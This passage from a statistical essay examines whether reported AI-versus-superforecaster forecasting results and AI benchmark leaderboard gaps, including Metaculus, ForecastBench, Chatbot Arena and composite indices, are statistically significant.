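| Multiple-choice | −32.9 | 17 | 9 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | 21 | 27 |
| Average with that season's mix | | −20.0 | −18.7 |

If the bots had kept their 2025 scores on each type of question, the new mix would have raised their average by only 1.3 points. The other 17.5 points came from smaller gaps within the types. The spring questions could still have differed in other ways. For example, 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the full bot tournament resolved as no, down from 80% in Q2 2025.

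The standard deviation of the head-to-head score also fell, from about 42 points per question to about 18. Two forecasters who give nearly the same probability get a head-to-head score near zero however the question resolves, so we would expect this drop if the bots' forecasts had moved closer to the professionals'. In summer the standard deviation seems to have gone back up to about 32, so the two teams may not be as close as they looked in spring.

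A head-to-head score can't show which side changed. The professionals may have become better as well, and those whom Metaculus asked said that learning to work as a team had helped them. One bot gives a rough yardstick, because it ran GPT-4o in every season with only small changes. It placed 4th of 55 in Q3 2024, 17th of 44 in the next quarter, 44th of 45 in the one after that, and 82nd of 96 in Q2 2025. The bots around it were clearly improving during the very period when the gap to the professionals failed to shrink. (A similar bot running Claude 3.5 Sonnet also fell, but less steadily.)

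Common shocks could also affect the measured improvement, since it compares different seasons. Treating each season as one observation, the difference between the first four seasons and the last two is 13.7 points, with a p-value of about 0.03. This p-value is slightly too low, because the split was chosen after looking at the results. A cruder calculation makes no assumption about the size of the shocks: if the six scores had come in random order, the probability of the two best coming last would be 1/15. The improvement is probably real, but six seasons are too few to be certain.

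The further rise from −1.25 in spring to −0.26 in summer could easily be due to chance (Wilson gives a p-value of 0.784).

Metaculus also ranks the professionals and bots as individuals. All ten professionals placed above every bot in Q2 2025, nine did in spring 2026, and four did that summer. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, although their trend looks steadier than that of the team scores. The professionals can see and discuss each other's forecasts, so their scores rise and fall together, and a little luck can move several of them past the best bot at once. In spring, the best professional averaged 25.3 points and the tenth-best 18.6. The leading bot, GreeneiBot2, averaged 20.5, with an interval from 14.4 to 26.5 that covers all ten professionals' averages.

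### Which places on the bot leaderboard could be luck?

The spring tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Metaculus ranks the bots by total score. The last column below shows each bot's lead over the next one, divided by the lead's approximate standard error, assuming that neighbouring bots' scores have a correlation of 0.9. This assumption is generous because a lower correlation would make every lead less significant.

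| Place | Bot | Total | Questions | Average | Lead over next | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GreeneiBot2 | 5,442 | 288 | 18.9 | 149 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Preseen-Atlas | 5,293 | 290 | 18.3 | 300 | 1.0 |
| 3 | SynapseSeer | 4,993 | 296 | 16.9 | 303 | 1.0 |
| 4 | manticAI | 4,690 | 293 | 16.0 | 528 | 1.6 |
| 5 | Preseen-Chestnut | 4,162 | 228 | 18.3 | 69 | 0.2 |
| 6 | cassi | 4,093 | 289 | 14.2 | 91 | 0.3 |
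| 7 | pgodzinai | 4,002 | 297 | 13.5 | 60 | 0.2 |
| 8 | CumulativeBot | 3,942 | 246 | 16.0 | 126 | 0.5 |
| 9 | mmBot | 3,816 | 290 | 13.2 | 66 | 0.2 |
| 10 | jonahSingerbot | 3,750 | 270 | 13.9 | | |

Each of these leads could be luck. The largest, manticAI's lead over Preseen-Chestnut, comes from answering 65 more questions, and manticAI's average was lower. When Metaculus removed the weights for related questions, the eighth- and tenth-place bots swapped places.

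Metaculus concludes that none of the top ten clearly differ from one another. That may go too far, because it rests on overlapping intervals, which can't establish a tie. GreeneiBot2's lead over tenth place is 2.0 standard errors if the two bots' scores are uncorrelated and 2.8 if their correlation is 0.5. The gap between the best and worst of ten bots has to be about 3.2 standard errors to be significant, so the lead would be significant if the correlation were about 0.6 or higher. Selecting these ten from a field of 173 raises that threshold further. Metaculus has the scores on individual questions and could settle this with a paired test.

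A second season provides some evidence that the top group isn't there by luck. Three of the ten bots on the Q2 2025 team, manticAI, pgodzinai and CumulativeBot, were also on the spring 2026 team. Ten bots drawn at random from the 173 spring entrants would include three or more of the earlier team only about 1% of the time. The makers had updated their bots between the two seasons, so their repeated success was probably due to the makers' skill or effort.

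Metaculus runs many of its own bots, which use the same prompt but different models. In spring, it compared eight models with the same models set to reason for longer. The longer-reasoning version won all eight comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of this happening by luck would be 1/256, but Metaculus notes that they weren't, because all the bots answered the same questions. For instance, if longer reasoning makes forecasts more confident, one season with few surprises could produce all eight wins. In Q2 2025, the results had been mixed, and o3 did worse with more reasoning.

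Metaculus also surveyed the bot makers and tested whether 33 features of their bots were linked to performance. Four had p-values below 0.05, compared with the one or two expected by chance. None remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

### ForecastBench's claim of parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had likely reached parity with superforecasters. It tested the hypothesis that each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters, using a one-sided bootstrap test:

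| Submission | p-value | Approximate shortfall, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 | 0.2 |
| xAI | 0.16 | 1.0 |
| xAI | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 | 1.1 |

None of these differences is significant, but that isn't enough to show parity. Showing parity requires an equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance, and the institute didn't give a margin. The institute says in its caveats that the results are more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead, which is fair. But a system somewhat worse than the superforecasters would also often fall short by one standard error.

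The institute also reported that Cassi was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. According to figures from Dominus, by August Cassi's average Brier loss was 0.0220 below the market's, and the superforecasters' was 0.0173 below. Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is therefore 0.0047. The two confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.012 for that lead, which gives a p-value of 0.70. Cassi could be anywhere from 0.029 better to 0.020 worse than the superforecasters, a range much wider than the superforecasters' lead over the market.

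The claim is stronger on dataset questions. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only those questions. The institute suggests that AI may have an advantage here because it can look up a lot of data and work out base rates. But the 17 results aren't independent, because they all use the same human forecasts from July 2024. If the superforecasters were unlucky that month, every submission benefits. A submission typically joins the preliminary leaderboard about ten days after it is made, so its first results also come from a single period.

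### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, replied within days. *Not So Fast* repeats the company's earlier complaint that the institute compares new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024, and adds several new ones.

The superforecasters seem to have worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. The benchmark is the median of 39 people's forecasts, so it benefits from averaging but not from the teamwork that improved accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. Even a proper demonstration of parity on ForecastBench would therefore not show that AI matches superforecasters as clients use them.

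Good Judgment also argues that the market questions test judgment less than the institute thinks. It cites two of the institute's examples, whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters can do much of the work on both with a database. This limits what the comparison measures, but doesn't bias it against people, since people and AI systems face the same kind of question.

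The most serious objection is that AI systems may be copying the market. The benchmark shows forecasters a market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. Dominus partly answers this objection by pointing out that the superforecasters saw the prices too, and that some of them cited the price when explaining their forecasts. Copying also can't explain a score better than the market's, though it can explain one nearly as good.

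As outside evidence, Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system matched the market but didn't beat it. According to its explanations, the system relied heavily on market data. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, and gives the example of September 2025, when they put the chance of a rate cut at 100% and the market's probability was a little over 90%. This is thin evidence. The Federal Reserve has eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test covers about a dozen decisions. If the market's probability was 92%, its Brier loss on the September decision was only 0.0064. A forecast of 100% will always beat 92% when the event happens, but a single miss would have added far more to the superforecasters' relative loss than many such wins could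 remove.

Good Judgment also quoted Metaculus's finding that professionals led the bots "by a large margin" in every season. That was accurate in July, but Metaculus has since published results from the two close seasons of 2026.

Good Judgment expects little from the institute's planned new round with superforecasters if the design stays the same. It would prefer an ongoing contest in which forecasters can update their forecasts, with questions from people who have real decisions to make.

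### Can anyone beat the market price?

Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entrants against the market in August 2026. With the false discovery rate held at 5%, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

The score in this test uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, although Dominus describes it as the price the entrants saw. The due-date price is ten days newer and more accurate. An entrant that submitted the price it saw would have a Brier loss about 0.0076 worse, and with enough questions it would be among the 442. The test therefore sets a somewhat harder standard than improving on the price entrants saw. Even by that easier standard, 204 of the 273 entrants on the published leaderboard did no better than copying the price, although this count compares scores without testing whether the differences are significant.

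Seeing the price helps models a great deal. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models with and without it on the same questions. Their median score on the Brier Index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 for always answering 50%. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, higher than the models' median even when they had the price.

Two entrants, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017), beat the market in a test that didn't correct for the number of entrants. The confidence intervals imply that these p-values are one-sided, so the two-sided ones are about twice as large. Dominus calculates that if none of the 90 entrants who weren't clearly worse than the market had a real edge, luck would make about two of them look significantly better.

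The finding that none survives correction depends on how the analyst sets up the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Dominus seems to have tested each direction separately. Among 527 tests for beating the market, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.0001 if no others are small, and 0.004 is far above that. If Dominus had instead applied one procedure to two-sided p-values, the hundreds of clear losers would have loosened the limit to about 0.04, and both Cassi and the superforecasters would have passed. Testing the directions separately is better here, because a combined procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries only across the whole list of 440 or so, and two false winners would hardly change that share.

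Dominus argues that an uncorrected test is still justified for Cassi and the superforecasters because other people had singled them out three weeks earlier. This is true of the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark before any results came in. The argument fails for Cassi because the institute singled it out for having the top score on market questions, and most of the same results went into the August test.

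The bootstrap resampled each entrant's questions individually, 2,000 times, without allowing for related questions, and Dominus describes no clustering. The superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions all date from one day in July 2024, less than four months before a US presidential election. An average correlation of only 0.004 between those questions would produce a design effect of about 1.2, enough to make the superforecasters' lead over the market statistically insignificant. Cassi's lead would lose significance at a design effect of about 1.7. Most of the 442 losses to the market are probably safer, because many of these entrants trail it by a wide margin, but the number of significant losses would fall.

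A forecaster could be better than the market and still fail to beat it in these tests, because small leads are hard to detect. With the superforecasters' 57 questions, a single test has 80% power only if the lead is at least 0.024, nearly a third of the market's average error of 0.077. Correcting for 527 tests makes the required lead even larger.

Trading profits are another kind of evidence. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), the founder of a forecasting company says that an AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. A trader's capital works like the e-values described earlier. If every price equalled the true probability, a trader who added no money would have at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 57,000. Such a gain would be overwhelming evidence if we had picked the trader in advance. But if a million people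 tried, up to 17 could do it by luck, and we would be more likely to hear about them than about the rest. The profit could also come from reacting to news faster than other traders, which ForecastBench doesn't measure.

### The Metaculus Cup

AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup of summer 2026, a contest open to people and bots. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), this was the first time an AI had won. In the spring Cup, people came first and second, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third.

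Alexander counts only about fifty questions in a Cup, and many forecasters enter. The spring Cup had 1,130 human entrants, though only 54 forecasters answered more than three quarters of the questions.

On 20 August, the bot laertes led the best human by 40 points. If the difference between two top forecasters has a standard deviation of 18 points per question, as it did between the two teams in the spring bot tournament, then the standard error of the difference in their totals over fifty questions is 18 × √50, or about 127 points. The lead was about a third of that, and the 128 points between first and fifth place are about one standard error. Individuals probably differ by more than teams do, which would make the standard error larger.

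AI systems taking both of the top two places adds little evidence that they forecast better than humans. In August, they held five of the top ten places. If those ten were equally good and luck decided their order, AI systems would take first and second 22% of the time, and first place half the time. With several Cups a year, a first AI victory was bound to come soon after AI systems became serious contenders.

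The five places in the top ten are more impressive than the win. Suppose ten of 60 serious contenders were AI systems. If all 60 were equally good and their luck was independent, five or more of the AI systems would reach the top ten less than 1% of the time. The real probability is higher, because AI systems often make similar forecasts and so tend to do well or badly together. Still, three of the top five in August had already done well in the spring bot tournament, where manticAI came fourth, cassi came sixth, and laertes was one of the ten bots on the team that faced the professionals.

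de Neufville, who works with Preseen and so has a reason to promote such results, compares them to exhibition matches and says that they don't establish equality with human forecasters. The Cup does show that the best AI systems belong among its strongest entrants. It would take many more than fifty questions to show that they are better than the best people there.

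## Do leaderboards of AI models survive the tests?

Most AI benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong, so McNemar's test can compare any two models on them. A table of overall scores doesn't show how many questions each model got right that the other got wrong, but it does limit the possible counts.

### A two-point gap on 544 questions

Humanity's First Exam, which Google researchers published in November 2026, has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, and the best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) gives three of the scores: 97.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 97.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 96.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

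Suppose one model scores 98% and another 96%. If they had answered separate sets of 544 questions, the standard error of the gap would be

√[(0.98 × 0.02 + 0.96 × 0.04) / 544] = 1.03 percentage points

The gap is then 1.94 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.053, which is just short of significance.

But the models answered the same questions. The stronger one made 11 errors and the weaker one 22, and the result of a paired test depends on how many questions both got wrong.

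| Errors in common | Only the weaker model wrong | Only the stronger model wrong | Exact McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 11 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 18 | 7 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 14 | 3 | 0.01 |
| 11 | 11 | 0 | 0.001 |

If the two models' errors were unrelated, we would expect them to share fewer than one error. Real models probably share more, because the same things are hard for them. Kelly and colleagues classed 73% of all wrong answers as errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects. Four shared errors would be enough to make the gap significant if the questions were independent.

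McNemar's test doesn't count questions that both models got right, so a split of 22 errors to 11 would be equally weak evidence on a benchmark of 5,000 questions. Once the best models have nearly solved a benchmark, comparisons between them depend on a few dozen errors.

Astra's lead over Sol is half a point, or about three questions. With one answer per question, the p-value would be 0.25 even in the case most favourable to Astra, where the models differ on only three questions and Astra gets all three right. But Kelly and colleagues sampled six answers to each question, so a paired t-test on the per-question averages could detect a difference that a test on single answers would miss.

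### Four versions of every question

The 544 questions form 136 families, each with a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. A model that fails one version is therefore likely to fail others.

The published scores show how strongly the errors cluster. On the benchmark's strict measure, a model passes a family only if all 16 of its answers are correct, from four attempts at each of four versions. Astra got 2.2% of its answers wrong. If those errors were spread at random, it would have passed 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, of the families, but it passed 92.4%. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in roughly ten families, where it got nearly three in ten answers wrong.

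The significance of the two-point gap depends on the correlation between loss differentials within a family. If this correlation is ρ, the design effect is 1 + 3ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, the p-values in the table rise to about 0.23, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04, so the gap is significant only if the weaker model makes every error the stronger model makes. Even then, the 11 extra errors might all come from three families. A test that counts families would then have a split of three to none, which is not significant.

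*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the benchmark's confidence intervals come from 10,000 bootstrap samples of whole families, which is the right way to allow for the variations. To compare two models, an analyst would bootstrap the difference between their scores in the same way. Outsiders can't do this for the full benchmark without the results on individual questions. Only 112 questions are public, the equivalent of 28 families, and Astra would fail only about two of those families.

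The strict measure separates the leading models better than single-try accuracy does. Among the top five, it ranges from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for Astra. With 136 families, the unpaired standard error of that gap is at most 4.1 points, so the gap is at least 2.9 standard errors. This is significant even though the comparison picks out the best and worst of five models, which raises the threshold to about 2.7 standard errors. The gap is about six times as large as the one in single-try accuracy, which more than makes up for there being only a quarter as many families as questions.

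It is less clear which models belong in the top five. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on the strict measure, 6.8 points below Carbon. That gap is 1.3 standard errors without pairing, and about 1.9 with pairing if the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5.

None of these calculations accounts for how the organisers chose the questions. They kept a seed question only if at least one of five older models (two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI) got it wrong at least once in four tries. If newer models have the same weaknesses as older ones from the same company, the benchmark may be slightly harder for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's, which took first and second place in single-try accuracy. This is speculation, but resampling the same questions couldn't reveal such a bias. Comparisons with the human raters, who averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, have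 a similar problem because the organisers kept only seed questions that at least three of four raters had answered correctly.

Researchers are also adding variations to older benchmarks. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tests 18 to 21 models on each of six benchmarks, with a median of seven to ten wordings per question. The smallest benchmark has 106 questions. More wordings give a better estimate of how a model handles each question, but a test with eight wordings of each of 106 questions still has only 106 clusters.

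### The best of 19 models on 92 pairs

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, the model has to pick the one that an experienced researcher preferred. Guessing gives 50%. The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 in first place. Ratings from other researchers agreed with the preferred answers 77% of the time.

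If a model is only guessing, the standard error of its score is √(0.25/92), or 5.2 points. Fable 5's 60% is therefore 1.9 standard errors above chance, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.055. Baig and colleagues describe this score as narrowly above chance and say that every other model is within two standard deviations of chance.

But Fable 5 is the best of 19 models. If all 19 had opinions unrelated to the researchers' and to one another's, the best would score 59.6% on average and the worst 40.4%, almost exactly the range that Baig and colleagues found. The order of the models on this leaderboard could easily be entirely due to luck.

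The pairs aren't independent either. They come from only 50 proposals, so the average proposal appears in 3.7 pairs. A model that underrates a proposal the researchers liked will get several pairs wrong at once. Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166.

The researcher's scores for the two proposals in a pair differ by at least two points on a five-point scale, so a given proposal will nearly always be preferred in all its pairs or rejected in all of them. If a model's ranking of the proposals is unrelated to the researchers' views, then on two pairs that share a proposal it will get both right, both wrong, or only one right, each a third of the time, so the two results have a correlation of 1/3. Each pair shares a proposal with about 5.4 others on average, so the design effect is about 1 + 5.4/3 = 2.8.

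That raises the standard error to 8.7 points and puts Fable 5 only 1.1 standard errors above chance. The true design effect may be smaller, since a model's choices between pairs need not follow one consistent ranking. The models' scores are also closer together than a standard error of 8.7 points would suggest, which points to a smaller design effect unless the models have similar tastes.

Part of the data gives better evidence of real ability. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, Fable 5 got 69% right. That is 3.3 standard errors above chance if the pairs are independent, and about 2.2 after a similar allowance for shared proposals. Baig and colleagues suggest that models do worse when both proposals answer the same prompt because they give too much weight to how well each one answers it. Still, this is the best model's best result, and it would be more convincing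 if it were repeated on new pairs.

The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers' 77% is about 2.5 standard errors, so a design effect of 1.6 would be enough to make it insignificant. Baig and colleagues warn that intervals of about ten points either way make the models difficult to compare. The benchmark would need about 200 independent pairs to have 80% power to distinguish a model that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses.

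### When the usual error bar fails

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that the usual error bars suit benchmarks with thousands of questions but are usually far too small for those with fewer than a few hundred. These error bars rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent values are approximately normally distributed.

The problem is easiest to see when a model gets every question right, because the formula √(a(1 − a)/n) then gives a standard error of zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 95% will get a perfect score on a 20-question test 36% of the time. Counting every possible score on that test, the nominal 95% interval contains the model's true accuracy only 64% of the time.

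Wilson's interval, which dates from 1927, works better. It includes every possible true accuracy that is less than 1.96 standard errors from the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that accuracy rather than from the score. For 20 right answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. In the same example, it contains the true accuracy 92% of the time. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely gives nearly the same range after a perfect score. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives of both kinds and provide software for the Bayesian ones.

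Many of the hardest benchmarks are small because expert tasks are expensive to write. A better interval shows how little a small benchmark can establish, but it doesn't add statistical power, and Wilson's interval still assumes that the questions are independent.

Some published leads are too small for any realistic benchmark to confirm. *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face* (Blanco, 2026) reports an audit of 44 leaderboards on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and upload their own scores. On one, first place was ahead of second by 0.05 points. If two models get different results on 5% of the questions in a benchmark scored right or wrong, detecting a gap that small with 80% power takes about 1.6 million independent questions.

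The audit checked whether anyone had verified the scores, not whether the gaps between them were significant. None of the 1,108 entries carried the platform's "verified" mark. The auditor, VIDRAFT, has a stake in these rankings because its own entries rank first on 11 of the 44 leaderboards.

### Rankings built from votes

Chatbot Arena has no answer key. Visitors to the site see two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one without knowing which models wrote them. A statistical model called Bradley–Terry turns the votes into scores. It gives each AI model a strength, and the gap between two strengths determines how often one beats the other:

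probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A lead of 100 points means the higher-scoring model wins about 64% of the votes between the two. Near equality, each percentage point of vote share corresponds to about seven points of score. After 1,000 independent votes between two closely matched models, the standard error of the gap is therefore about 11 points, and a 95% interval of plus or minus five points would take about 18,500 votes. Votes comparing either model with others also help estimate the gap, because they connect the two models indirectly. But one person may cast many votes, so an analyst should cluster the votes by voter.

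*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) finds that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the data, changes the top-ranked model from GPT-4-1106-preview to GPT-4-0125-preview. GPT-4-0125-preview had lost both votes to much weaker models, one to Vicuna-13b and the other to StripedHyena-Nous-7b.

Upsets like these have a large effect because each vote moves a model's score in proportion to the gap between the result and the predicted probability. If Bradley–Terry gives a model a 95% chance of winning, the gap is 0.05 for a win and −0.95 for a loss, so a loss moves the score 19 times as far as a win.

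Even so, two votes can't move a score far. If a model has 5,000 votes and p(1 − p) averages 0.2, where p is its predicted chance of winning, its score has a standard error of 1/√(0.2 × 5,000) = 0.032 on the log-odds scale, or 5.5 points. Removing two upset losses raises the score by only about a third of a point. If that changes the leader, the two models were practically tied, and a confidence interval for the gap would have shown this too.

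The exercise is more informative when the lead is significant, because a statistically significant lead can still depend on a small number of bad votes. With the same numbers, and the same standard error for both models, a lead would have to be about 15 points to be significant. Removing about 90 of the second model's upset losses, less than 2% of its votes, would erase that lead. The standard error allows for chance differences among honest voters, but not for a small group of careless or dishonest ones.

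### Publishing the best of ten variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes another way to move up Arena's rankings. At the time, Arena let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. The Bradley–Terry calculation assumes an unbiased sample of results, but this practice left out the disappointing ones.

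In the paper's simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so this gain implies that the variants' scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points. For a model with a few thousand votes, luck in the votes causes much less variation than that. If luck gives each score a standard error of 5 to 10 points, choosing the best of ten identical models raises the score by only about 8 to 15 points.

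A gain of 100 points would therefore have to come mostly from real differences in how much voters like the variants, or from scores based on very few votes. If voters do prefer the chosen variant, its score should stay about the same with new votes. The ranking is still unfair to companies that tested only one variant, because it partly reflects how many variants each company could test.

The paper also reports experiments on the live site, in which submitting several variants gave an advantage even when the models were identical or only slightly different. With identical models, the gain is entirely luck. Arena could remove that gain by calculating the published score only from votes cast after the company had chosen its variant. Companies would still benefit from having more variants to choose from.

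### How precise is a combined index?

Single benchmarks are noisy and narrow, so several organisations combine many of them into one score. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026). Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the index's nine tests, with the weight and number of questions for each, which is enough to estimate a rough standard error.

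The table assumes that a model gets 65% on every test, that questions are independent, and that repeated answers don't reduce the noise. Each test adds its squared weight times its variance to the variance of the index.

| Test | Questions | Weight | Standard error of the test (points) | Share of the index's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 15% | 5.7 | 27% |
| CritPt (hard subset) | 40 | 10% | 7.5 | 21% |
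| AA-Briefcase | 91 | 15% | 5.0 | 21% |
| FrontierCode | 132 | 15% | 4.2 | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench | 66 | 10% | 5.9 | 13% |
| GDP.pdf | 100 | 5% | 4.8 | 2% |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 10% | 1.5 | 1% |
| AA-Omniscience | 3,000 | 15% | 0.9 | 1% |
| AutomationBench | 657 | 5% | 1.9 | 0.3% |

The standard error of the whole index comes to 1.6 points. Artificial Analysis runs five of the tests three or five times, and if question difficulty is evenly spread, the repeats lower the figure to about 1.3. (AA-Briefcase scores come from pairwise comparisons between models, so its row is only a stand-in.)

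The index has more than 5,000 questions, but the five tests at the top of the table, which have 399 questions in total, account for 96% of its variance. Doubling the number of questions in CritPt from 40 to 80 would reduce that variance by about a tenth, while doubling the 3,000 in AA-Omniscience would hardly change it.

Leads of one or two points on this index could easily be luck. With a standard error of 1.3 to 1.6 points for each model, a lead has to be about 3.6 to 4.6 points to be significant if the two models' scores are uncorrelated. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible because the models answer the same questions, 2.6 to 3.2 points are enough. These thresholds apply to two models chosen in advance, so the leader of a large field needs a larger lead.

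Shared sources make the index less precise. The 91 tasks in AA-Briefcase come from only four scenarios. If results within a scenario had a correlation of just 0.1, the 91 tasks would carry as much information as 29 independent ones, and the standard error of the index would rise from 1.6 to 2.0 points. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) is about planning evaluations to account for shared sources.

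All of this concerns the average score on these nine tests. People usually read an index as a measure of general ability, which makes the choice of tests another source of error. With these weights, the nine tests are equivalent to eight equally weighted ones. Suppose the gap between two models varies from test to test with a standard deviation of six points. The standard error of the overall gap is then 6/√8 = 2.1 points, and a lead has to be about five points to be significant, even if every test has an unlimited number of questions. This calculation treats the nine tests as a random sample of possible tests, which they aren't, but it gives some idea of how much another reasonable selection could change the order.

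The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, also merges many benchmarks into one scale, so the choice of benchmarks matters. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra rank highest on it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.
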